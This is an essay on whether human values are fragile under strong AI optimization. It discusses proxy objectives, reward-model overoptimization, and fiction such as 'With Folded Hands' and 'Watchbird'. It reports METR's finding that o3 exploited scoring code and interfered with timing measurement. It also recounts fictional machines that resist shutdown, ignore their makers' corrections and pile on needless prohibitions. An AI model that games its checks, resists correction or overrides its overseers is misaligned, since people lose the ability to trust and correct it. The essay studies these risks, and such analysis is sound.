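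There is a good case that consciousness is critical, because pleasure, friendship and the enjoyment of beauty all seem to need someone to experience them. The case for boredom is weaker. Some readers of *Value is Fragile* did not share the intuition that endless repetition of a superb experience would be worthless, and anyone who thinks the value of good moments adds up will count each repetition as a gain.

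### Why a pleasant future might fall far short

The fullest recent treatment of this question is *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. They use gambles to define the values in between, so a future is worth more than 0.5 if having it for certain is better than a coin toss between that best future and extinction. They claim that few futures are worth more than 0.5 unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes.

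MacAskill and Moorhouse test the claim on a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this future could miss most of the value that was possible. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilization spread across a galaxy could be worth billions of times as much. The people in this utopia might also own conscious digital beings, or have the wrong theory of what makes a life go well. If only experience matters, the best use of resources may be to build machines that feel bliss, and a society full of friendship and learning would waste most of its opportunities. But a universe of blissful machines would lose nearly everything if friendship and learning matter for themselves. No choice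 avoids a large loss on every reasonable view, and the inhabitants might never notice that they had chosen badly.

To show how one flaw can do so much damage, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of several factors. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the third score brings the product down to 0.021. They then suppose that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the expected average is 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores about 0.034, which is only about 7 percent of the roughly 0.48 scored by a future better than 999 in a thousand.

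These figures assume that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well might also be better at deciding how many people there should be, and if so, very good futures would be less rare than the model implies. Multiplying the factors is also an assumption, which MacAskill and Moorhouse support with the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. Such a life may well be closer to an average one than to the best, but few people would call it nearly worthless, which it would be if the goods in a life strictly multiplied.

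The two philosophers acknowledge that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, and they don't infer from it that the future will probably go badly. The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

A future with only a small fraction of the best future's value could still be very good. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the example of today's world with all the harm and pain removed, which might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible but would still be a wonderful place to live. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that an endlessly replayed moment or a universe of paperclips would contain almost nothing good.

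### Errors in learned values

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questioned the argument in a 2019 post. In the usual examples, somebody writes a definition of a good future and forgets an entire item, such as consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and leaving out the nostrils. A program that learns faces from many pictures makes different mistakes, and most of the faces it generates pass as faces. She expected an AI that learned human values from examples to be slightly off in the same way, and thought its mistakes would be much less likely to destroy everything. She suspected that even a written description might come quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

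Grace focused more on the assumption that an AI takes over the world suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually while people can still modify it, the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Corporations and political processes already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them. She thought that by the time AI makes most decisions, its values might be good enough to produce a wondrous utopia, though perhaps not the best one imaginable.

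About a year later, the AI researcher Alex Turner reviewed Grace's post and the discussion beneath it. He complained that people were arguing about whether value is fragile without saying what it might be fragile to. Turner took fragility to mean how much worse the outcome gets when a system's goals are changed in a given way. That depends on the change and on how the system uses its goals. The same flawed goals would do more damage in a machine that seeks the highest possible score than in one that settles for a good option. Turner thought Grace was right to ask for further argument before concluding that AI will go badly. But he thought her point about correction concerned how people will build and control AI, which Yudkowsky's original claim had left open.

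Turner also mentions a result showing that a small error causes only a small loss per choice if "small" means that the machine's score is close to the true value for every possible outcome. Suppose a machine scores outcomes from 0 to 1, is never off by more than 0.05, and chooses the outcome it scores highest. At worst, it has overrated that outcome by 0.05 and underrated the best one by 0.05, so its choice is at most 0.10 worse than the best. This holds however powerful the machine is, although the losses can add up over a long series of choices.

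Fragility therefore has to involve errors that take up little of the description but make the machine badly misjudge some outcomes, not errors that are small for every outcome. If the description leaves out consciousness, for example, the machine ranks futures full of people almost correctly but gives a high score to a lifeless universe that deserves 0.

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, had made a related point in the most popular reply to Grace. He argued that two things a person sees as close may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, and that nobody knows how to state the human sense of closeness formally. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning seems good at learning such things, and predicted that image models trained on richer data would acquire roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, and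 said that nobody could check whether the concepts matched. They disagreed partly because Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth thought an AI nobody could verify was of no use for safety, just as an engineer wouldn't trust a record-breaking bridge only because smaller ones had stood.

In a further exchange about the example of faces, Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, said he would be impressed when the image that a system rated as most facelike looked human. Some evidence supports him. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns unless they add constraints. Another participant answered that modern image generators avoid this problem. They combine a model of what images are normally like with a check that the image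 fits the request, so they produce a plausible face rather than the one with the highest score. An AI could in principle choose plans the same way, by looking for a plausible future that people would like.

Grace's analogy holds for systems that produce typical examples of what they have learned, while Soares's objection applies to systems that search for the maximum. Nobody has settled which kind future AI will be. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) treats the claim that superhuman systems are likely to pursue goals as the first step in the usual argument for catastrophe. One reason she gives for expecting this is that systems that pursue goals would be economically useful.

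### How large the humanoids' error is

Williamson's "With Folded Hands" shows a large error in the description of human values, rather than a small one. Suppose we score the humanoids from 0 to 1 on ten goods from Frankena's list. They score close to 1 on life, health, comfort, peace and security, and close to 0 on freedom, knowledge, achievement, adventure and self-expression. A reader who adds the scores will conclude that about half the value is left, while one who multiplies them will conclude that almost none is. Someone else might pick a different ten, but any fair selection would include several goods that the humanoids take away.

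Sledge thinks the futility of life under the humanoids is worse than death. None of the formulas allows so harsh a verdict, because a score made from numbers between 0 and 1 can't fall below 0, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse give to extinction. Sledge acted on his view by publishing his science on several planets to help people resist, although it had already led to one ruinous war. In effect, he preferred a gamble between freedom and extinction to the certainty of being looked after. Some of his neighbors on Wing IV said they were happy under the humanoids, but this is weak evidence that they disagreed with him, since the humanoids had altered many people's minds to make them say so.

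A reader could argue that the story does show fragility, because the directive omits only freedom and the other losses follow from that. People who were free to take risks could go back to their laboratories and sports, and get knowledge and adventure for themselves. Freedom would then be a critical good, and Sledge's rule would need only one more clause. This reading fits Aurora's needles and novels fairly well, but not Gay's violin, which the humanoids never took away.

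The story also doesn't meet the other half of Carlsmith's definition, because the humanoids don't pursue their goal anywhere near its limit. They control many planets, but they leave people in recognizable houses, with elaborate dinners and walks in the park. A machine whose only goal was to prevent harm, and which pursued that goal to the limit, might keep each person unconscious in a padded vault. The directive leaves out so much that even moderate pursuit of it ruins life in Two Rivers, much as a machine that pursued paperclips only moderately would still leave little for people to enjoy.

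### A near miss on Mars

Yudkowsky posted his own story about a protective machine, *Failed Utopia #4-2*, about a week before *Value is Fragile*. Its hero, Stephen Grass, wakes in a stone cell to find that a long-lost fingertip has grown back and his wedding ring is gone. A withered figure tells him a tale about a genie, and a beautiful woman in the cell explains that the figure is an artificial intelligence. Its maker wished for people to be happy and added exactly 107 precautions, including that the machine must not want to lie or to tamper with anyone's mind.

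It has obeyed all of them. It has stopped Stephen from aging and made lethal violence impossible. It has left him and his neighbors without industry or fast travel, so that they will have science and technology to rebuild. But it has also decided that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible without altering their minds, which it won't do. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created an ideal companion for each person. Stephen's is the woman in his cell, who is five minutes old. She pities him and says she wouldn't have done this to anyone, but she also looks guiltily triumphant. The machine expects him to be considerably happier from about next week, though he won't see his wife or daughter for decades.

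One precaution requires the machine to die if 90 percent of people ask it to. The figure has reached 89.8 percent when Stephen adds his request. The machine vanishes soon afterward, but everything it has done remains.

The mistake here is much smaller than Sledge's. People on Mars can work, explore, invent things and govern themselves. The only supervision the machine mentions leaving behind is a set of guards in the air that prevent lethal violence. The main things the precautions failed to protect were people's attachment to the families they already had and their right to refuse a happier life. The precautions did stop the machine from using drugs, lies and brain surgery, but it then found a way to make people happy that its maker had never thought to forbid.

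However, the loss is far from total, and many of Yudkowsky's readers weren't sure anything had been lost. The economist Robin Hanson remarked that Stephen and everyone else would be deliriously happy two weeks later, and asked what Stephen would think after a year or a decade. Another reader struggled to find reasons not to prefer this world to the present one. Others were most frightened by the happiness, because by the time the men could build spaceships they would no longer want to go home. Stephen's Mars fits Grace's picture of an imperfect but recognizable utopia at least as well as it fits the claim that a small error loses nearly everything.

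Neither Williamson nor Yudkowsky wrote a story in which a small error leaves nothing of value. In their stories, Stephen can still grieve for his wife and Underhill can still miss his doorknobs. A story in which nothing of value remained would be difficult to tell from a character's point of view, because a universe without consciousness would have no characters, and a mind replaying its favorite moment forever wouldn't object.

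## How strong pursuit of a partial goal destroys what it leaves out

Carlsmith's definition of fragility applies only to very intense optimization. Intensity matters so much because of how an optimizer treats the things its objective leaves out.

### Variables missing from the objective

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a set of variables when its objective depends on only some of them. He wrote that such a system will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp.

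Suppose a machine plans routes for a delivery company, and its objective counts only the parcels delivered each day. Two schedules that deliver the same number of parcels get the same score, even if one leaves the drivers eight hours of sleep and the other leaves them three. If cutting an hour of sleep gets one more parcel delivered, the schedule with less sleep scores higher, no matter how little the drivers already sleep. A weak planner that compares a few ordinary schedules may never find one that exhausts the drivers. A strong planner searches far more schedules and finds the exhausting ones, because only those schedules get the last few parcels delivered.

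The word "often" matters in Russell's sentence because a variable missing from the objective is at risk only when changing it helps with something the objective includes. The color of the drivers' shirts is missing too, but it has no effect on deliveries, so the planner has no reason to change it. Russell gave a reason to expect many missing variables to be at risk. In a passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes at greater length, he argued that any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire physical and computational resources, because these help with almost any task. Most of what people value takes up land, energy, materials or time, so a machine that seeks more of these for its task competes with nearly everything of value that its objective omits.

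### Ten units of safety and freedom

A small example shows when the harm begins. Suppose a society divides ten units of effort between safety and freedom, and the true value of its situation is the product of the two. It starts with 2 units of safety and 8 of freedom, for a value of 16. A machine whose only objective is safety then moves units from freedom to safety, one at a time.

| Safety | Freedom | True value | Change from the row above |
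|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | +5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | +3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | −3 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | −5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

The machine's score rises by one at every step, so the score doesn't show that (5, 5) is the best split. A machine that could move at most three units would stop there, which would be ideal for this society. A stronger one with the same objective would continue to (10, 0) and destroy everything.

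People who judged the machine by its early results would be pleased with it, because they are better off than at the start until safety reaches 8. The whole net loss comes in the last two steps. Giving up the first unit of freedom raises total value by five points, and giving up the last lowers it by nine.

A clause requiring the machine to leave at least 4 units of freedom would prevent nearly all of the damage. The machine would stop at (6, 4), with a value of 24. This works because freedom is the only thing the objective leaves out. If the objective also left out knowledge and friendship, a clause protecting freedom would not stop the machine from taking what it needed from those two.

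The harm also depends heavily on defining true value as the product of safety and freedom. If true value were their sum, every row would be worth 10 and the machine would do no harm. A general argument therefore has to state which kinds of value and which kinds of limits make the loss certain.

### When the loss is certain

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out such conditions. It describes the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually, never leaves the set of possible states, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

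Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose that a missing attribute ended slightly above its floor. The robot could lower it a little and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not finished. Russell's remark was that this often happens, and the theorem shows that it always happens when the robot settles into a final state. This explains why the machine in the example ends at (10, 0).

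Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this first result isn't surprising and that the final state need not be bad, since people may tolerate a missing attribute at its minimum. Their main theorem gives a condition under which the final state must be bad. For any level of value, however low, the robot will end at or below that level if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any optimization method and whichever attributes the proxy mentions.

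The theorem requires that, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that it doesn't extend without limit. Changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This condition is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a path along which the robot maximizes the proxy while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

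The condition rules out the case in which one unit of safety always makes up for one unit of freedom. In that case, people could lose any amount of freedom and be no worse off, provided that they gained as much safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that value can still be a sum of separate goods and meet the condition, if each extra unit of a good adds less value relative to the resources it uses. The product in the example is close to this case, because taking its logarithm turns it into a sum without changing which splits are better than others. The theorem therefore applies even when goods add together, unless a gain in one good can make up for any loss in another.

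Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommendation service shows that a low enough floor is just as important. The service's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes.

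Suppose that such a service starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The total could rise to 20, with all four scores at 5. If no score can go below zero, the service ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. This leaves users about an eighth worse off than when they started, which is not a catastrophe. The much greater losses in the theorem require some attribute that can fall so far that no possible gain elsewhere would compensate.

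The theorem also assumes that the robot continues until the proxy can go no higher, and that nobody changes it in the meantime. It doesn't specify when the losses begin. A robot could do good for a century before value starts to fall, and somebody might switch it off long before then.

### Stopping in time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to forbid the robot to change anything that its proxy objective doesn't mention. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. This rule is hard to impose when nobody can list everything the robot must leave alone.

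The other remedy is for people to look at the world at regular intervals and then give the robot a new proxy or turn it off. This can't help against a robot that destroys a great deal of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain, and people who expect the worst should switch that robot off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, people can build the proxy from the attributes that currently add most to value for the resources they use. Every gain in that proxy is a real gain in value for some distance from the starting point. The robot must not change the world faster than people can respond or interfere with their ability to change the proxy.

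In the table, safety is the right proxy at the starting point of (2, 8), because another unit of safety is worth four times as much there as another unit of freedom. At (5, 5) the two are equally valuable, and beyond that point the proxy should be freedom. On a sympathetic reading, Sledge's mistake was to make the Prime Directive permanent. Safety was extremely scarce when he wrote it, and it may have been a good rule for the ruins of Wing IV. But the humanoids took it to places like Two Rivers, where safety was not what people lacked most.

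Another approach is to limit how hard the machine optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on this approach, including one from 2016 by Jessica Taylor, who proposed a machine that picks at random from the top few percent of a range of ordinary actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Such a machine would be unlikely to choose the rare, extreme plans that push a variable left out of its goal to its minimum. It would also miss some of the best plans, so its owners would give up some performance for safety.

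### Measurements in trained models

The rise and fall in the table also occurs in real systems. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices which of two answers they would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and checking it against real people thousands of times would be expensive, so the researchers replaced the people with a large reward model with six billion parameters. They used it to choose between answers in about 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and recorded how the large one scored them.

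The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. One method was to generate many answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. For this method, the gain in the large model's score fitted the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). The value in the example of safety and freedom has the same form, since it equals s(10 − s) for s units of safety. With larger proxies, the large model's score peaked higher and declined more slowly.

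These results support the claim that early improvement is no evidence that improvement will continue. They are weaker evidence of catastrophe, because the large reward model only approximates human judgment. The decline was also limited to the quality of written answers, and people could stop it by ending the training earlier.

In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited its scoring code in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks in which it could see that code. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in less than 1 percent of attempts. In one case, o3 had to make a program run faster. Its solution found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with how the running time was measured. METR's figures only measure how often this happened, so they can't show where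 improvement turns into harm. But they show that a capable system may go straight to a high score without first going through a stage of doing the job well.

### Means mistaken for ends

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something that was only meant as a step toward the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which a slight error of this kind is ruinous. An agent can go to a final goal, which carries a large reward, or to an intermediate goal, which is useful only for reaching the final one. The objective is correct except that it also gives the intermediate goal a twentieth of the final reward. The agent then goes to the intermediate goal and stays there.

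The agent stays at the intermediate goal because it maximizes its average reward over time. After reaching the final goal, it has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the final goal is worth 100 and each round takes a thousand steps. Pursuing the final goal then earns an average of 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal earns 5 per step. That 5 is entirely error, so the agent never gets any of the reward its makers cared about.

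This is consistent with the result Turner mentioned, that an error which is small for every outcome can cause only a small loss per choice. The error of 5 is small compared with 100 but fifty times as large as the 0.1 available at each step. When valuable things are rare and take a long time to reach, a small constant reward for something else can outweigh them.

Safety is plausibly a means that people could mistake for an end. Frankena lists security among the things valued for their own sake, but a good deal of its value comes from what people do with the life it preserves. When the humanoids take away Aurora's needles and novels to protect her, they remove much of what she wanted protection for.

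### The growing list of prohibitions

The humanoids' service in "With Folded Hands" at first brings real improvements, as in the part of the table where value is rising. In the Astounding Science Fiction text, Underhill receives an advertising booklet with pictures of a woman before and after the humanoids arrive: she stoops over a stove, then relaxes while a humanoid serves her; she types wearily, then lies on a beach; she works at an industrial machine, then dances while a humanoid runs it. Aurora is radiant on the first evening of her free trial.

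The prohibitions come later, and many of the later ones prevent very little harm. Car accidents kill people, so there is a serious case for having humanoids drive. Stoves and kitchen knives cause burns and cuts. The bathroom taps are a more doubtful danger. In the story as reprinted in Silverberg's *Men and Machines*, Underhill can't work them because somebody might try to drown himself. He can't open the windows either, because a person might fall or jump. The humanoids take away his son's boxing gloves, slingshot and spinning tops, and the archery set that Aurora bought the summer before. Eventually they object to wooden blocks because of splinters, and to Aurora's novels, which can't injure anyone.

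Together these cases follow the pattern of the table, though Williamson doesn't arrange them strictly in order of danger. Each new prohibition adds less to safety and takes more from what remains of ordinary life. A machine that compared the gain with the loss would stop adding prohibitions somewhere between the car and the novels. The humanoids can't make that comparison because the Prime Directive gives no value to the freedom to read an unhappy book.

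The humanoids also announce where the process will end. One promises Underhill complete supervision and asks him to drive safely until then, during "this temporary emergency while our service is incomplete." Later, another says it will assign a separate unit to each member of his family once he signs over his property. The humanoids follow the same rule throughout but apply it to a growing share of life.

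Williamson therefore anticipated this part of the later argument more clearly than the claims about complexity and fragility. Sledge complains that he never meant the directive to be applied so thoroughly. It helps people when the machines apply it a little, but ruins their lives when they apply it fully. The makers of the safety machine might make the same complaint as it moved past (5, 5).

The story does not match the theorem exactly. In the theorem, early gains occur even if the robot has no plan for winning people over. The humanoids have such a plan, which Sledge helped design, and it includes the free trial. At dinner, Underhill suspects that the marvelous pastries are bait. Some of the early benefit in the story is therefore a sales technique, and would exist even if the humanoids were already powerful enough to take over the town in a day.

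Some of the losses don't come from competition for scarce resources. The humanoids have plenty of energy and materials, and Underhill's new house is far more luxurious than the old one. When they refuse him doorknobs, they say that their service includes every task and don't mention danger. The theorem can cover this if tasks are the scarce resource, since Underhill can't do what a humanoid has already done for him. It is harder to apply to Gay's violin, because she could still play as much as she liked.

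### A concept that spreads

In Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953), which appears in his *Short Fiction*, flying machines built to prevent murder also do a great deal of good at first, but their idea of the task changes as they work. They recognize the brain waves and glandular changes of a person about to kill, swoop down and deliver an electric shock. Some murderers don't show these signs, so the watchbirds have learning circuits that let them look for new kinds of murder and share what they find. Without the circuits, they would stop an estimated 70 percent of murders. Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, dislikes letting the machines make such decisions, but the government wants the most advanced model.

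His chief engineer, Macintyre, tells him that the circuits define murder as an act of violence by one living organism that breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. Macintyre thinks this definition is foolproof. At first the watchbirds stop a frightened robber from shooting a grocer, and kill a professional gunman who feels nothing as he takes aim. Violent crime falls by half, and then by half again.

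Then a watchbird knocks out a man working in a slaughterhouse. Gelsen decides that the packers should mechanize, and that the circuits may need slight adjustment. Other watchbirds stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, a hunter, and a fisherman whose family is starving. One shocks an old man who is about to swat a fly, and his weak heart fails. Another keeps a surgeon from making an incision, and the patient dies.

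When engineers try to switch some of the watchbirds off, the others conclude that watchbirds are living organisms too and stop returning to the factory. They extend this reasoning to other machines, so nobody may turn off a car or a radio. They finally decide that the Earth is alive and forbid plowing. Crops go unharvested, and famine begins. The watchbirds ignore starvation because it results from failing to act, and they look only for acts of violence.

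The machines in Sheckley's "Watchbird" at first carry a fixed rule too far, as Williamson's humanoids do, and only later learn a wrong one. Macintyre's definition covers any "living organism", so the watchbirds are applying it as written when they protect cattle, fish and flies. They go beyond it when they count themselves as alive, and then cars, radios and the planet.

The two faults would need different repairs. If Gelsen had got his way and left out the learning circuits, the watchbirds would have missed some murders but would probably have stopped the rest without attacking motorists. Preventing the humanoids from learning would not have helped Underhill in the same way, since they tell him about complete supervision within days of arriving. In the table, Williamson's machines move steadily toward (10, 0) under a fixed score, while Sheckley's change what the score measures, so the original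 table would no longer describe what they are doing.

The watchbirds also don't need great power to cause a disaster. There are only thousands of them, and Sheckley remarks that a billion could not have protected everything they were trying to protect. People give up farming and fishing because they can't tell when a watchbird will appear. Even homicide, which the watchbirds were built to prevent, rises by 50 percent because they are busy guarding cars and attacking spiders. In Russell's case, by contrast, the system does very well on the variables in its objective and the damage falls on the others. The famine fits his remark better, because the objective left out deaths from hunger, so the watchbirds had no reason to prevent them.

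The wider definition also makes the watchbirds more violent. Because more things now count as murder, they record more murders, infer that mild shocks have failed, and begin to shock to kill. If a human police force started counting trodden grass as a killing, its figures would rise too, but someone would presumably notice that the new definition had caused the increase.

Sheckley's characters discuss the reason for the failure more directly than Williamson's do. Macintyre says that everyone assumed the watchbirds would think as people do, and that the makers should have qualified the conditions. He believes the machines only need to learn that some things that look like murder are not. Gelsen replies that people would first have to know exactly what murder is and why, and that if they knew this, they wouldn't need the watchbirds. His reply resembles Yudkowsky's conclusion about the burning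 building, that a wish is safe only if it contains everything the wisher cares about. But Gelsen is speaking about one word, "murder", and his lesson is different. He wants people to stop giving machines responsibilities that belong to humans, however well anyone defines the terms.

The manufacturers ignore him and build the Hawks, armored machines that hunt watchbirds. The Hawks learn faster than the watchbirds, and in the rush nobody gave them restricting circuits. On the last page, a Hawk closing in on a watchbird has just discovered that there are other kinds of living organisms to kill.

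## Whether a machine that understood people would have acted differently

Macintyre hopes that a watchbird with a better grasp of the word "murder" would leave surgeons and fishermen alone. Learning more about people should correct a machine that misbehaves because it doesn't know what they want. But a machine may also know what people want and disregard it because its objective gives their wishes no weight. Learning more about people would not change that objective, and it would make the machine harder to outwit.

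Writers on AI have argued for more than a decade about whether the warnings concerned machines that misunderstand people or machines that understand people but pursue the wrong goal. Williamson's story helps to separate these faults because he put a machine of each kind in Underhill's house.

### What the humanoids know

The old household android does not understand people. In the text printed in Astounding Science Fiction, androids "could never learn to cope with human unpredictability." This one is still harmless, because it stops when Underhill gives the order correctly.

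The humanoids cope with unpredictability very well. They learn Underhill's name by reading the business cards inside his case. One of them correctly tells him that the free demonstration will make most people glad to sign over their property. They discover Sledge's secret project, and they notice Underhill's fear on the last drive home.

The humanoids also hear people object plainly. Aurora says in front of one that she hates them all, and asks her husband if the family can ever get rid of them. It replies that its function is to serve all men forever, and explains why it had to take her candy. When Underhill accuses another humanoid of choking the life out of mankind, it answers, in Moskowitz's text, that others have protested, "But only at first," so it already knows this complaint and how such complaints usually end.

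Sledge's case is the clearest. He wrote the Prime Directive, so nobody is better placed to explain its purpose. When he tries to change it, the humanoids tell him that he has become as dangerous as any man. They now know that their maker intended something else, and they use that knowledge to protect the directive from him.

A few details suggest ignorance as well. The humanoid that offers plastic blocks either misses Underhill's sarcasm or ignores it. When Underhill says that smothering men with care doesn't make them happy, another humanoid tells him to wait and see, as if they disagreed about a fact. But the humanoids had already told Sledge that many people needed drastic treatment before they could be happy under the directive. They knew that the service by itself made these people miserable, yet they treated the people and left the service unchanged, so their main fault is indifference.

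### Loosemore's objection

Some critics think that no machine could be both so clever and so indifferent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues this at length. Its title refers to a *New Yorker* article in which Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer that is told to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore also quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about a machine that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such results perverse instantiation, meaning that the machine satisfies a stated goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it makes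 the same proposal.

The disagreement predates his paper. Yudkowsky described an AI whose goal was defined by a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and suggested that it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered in 2006 that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

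According to Loosemore, people who expect such disasters have in mind one kind of design, which represents facts and goals as explicit statements and chooses whatever scores highest on a formula. He criticizes these designs for a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that once the machine reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may be wrong.

Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning sometimes fails, because many of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan was one of these failures, it could carry on only by acknowledging that it is fallible while acting as though it were not. Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could accept that contradiction, and that the scenarios make sense only if the machine replies "I don't care."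 He predicts that it would redesign itself to take as much context into account as possible. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the paper for an online forum, is more guarded and says the redesign would make the machine "(probably) safer".

He recommends building a different kind of mind from the start, one whose many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. No single badly written goal could then control its behavior. He thinks human minds work this way, and points out that about seven billion of them exist, while nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind.

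Whether there is a contradiction depends on the machine's goal. If it is trying to do what its programmers want, their protest is strong evidence of a mistake, and Loosemore is right that a clever machine would stop. If its goal is instead to produce a certain chemical state in human brains, the protest is true but irrelevant, because the machine has reasoned correctly from a goal that its programmers chose badly. Loosemore offers "I don't care" as an absurd reply, but his opponents think such a machine would say exactly that.

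Yudkowsky considered an AI with extra code for checking its goals against its programmers' intentions, and warned that it might rewire the programmers until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. The answer depends on how the programmers wrote the check. The machine couldn't rewire them if it followed a rule to ask first and not influence the answer, but it would have a reason to if its goal were to maximize their satisfaction. Loosemore is therefore right that some designs would avoid this outcome, though someone would still have to define what counts as influencing the answer.

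### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". His main point is that programmers have to give an AI its first goals when neither they nor the AI understands human values well. The AI may later understand those values better than anyone, but by then it will already have goals, and it will use what it learns to pursue them.

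Bensinger argues that programmers would also have to code any instruction telling a young AI to replace its goals with better ones as soon as it knows enough. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he writes that there is "no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean" by such an instruction. The programmers have to supply signs by which the AI can recognize good values, and they may get the signs wrong.

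A 2017 research agenda from MIRI, which Barnett also quotes, gives a human example. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. Understanding the process that made them doesn't change what they want. This is a good answer to Loosemore, because these people have the kind of mind he recommends and nobody calls them incoherent.

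Sledge's confrontation with the Central closely resembles the conversation Loosemore imagined. The designer tells the machine that it has applied its goal in a way he never meant, but fails to persuade it. Events in Williamson's story also follow the order Bensinger describes. Sledge wrote the directive before the humanoids had met anyone but him. They learned most of what they know about human beings later, and used all of it to serve the directive more efficiently.

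### What language models changed

Bensinger assumed that a machine would get its goals before it understood people. Large language models instead learn a great deal about human values from text before developers train them to behave in particular ways.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this should make MIRI's writers more optimistic. He distinguished understanding human values from having a usable statement of them, meaning a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome would be. A machine could understand human values and still lie or stay silent about them, so its understanding alone doesn't give people that function. He agreed that MIRI's writers had always expected advanced AI to understand people, but they had also described the function as hard to get. Nate Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no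 easy task."

Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had gone a long way toward providing this function. It gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally carried out requests as people meant them. He expected developers to be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment. He didn't claim that this ability would make a machine care about the answer.

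Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Barnett had overlooked a step in the argument. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because getting any goal into an AI's preferences is unreliable, and a complicated goal is harder and more dangerous to get in than a simple one. The complexity, he said, was never supposed to make wishes hard for a machine to predict.

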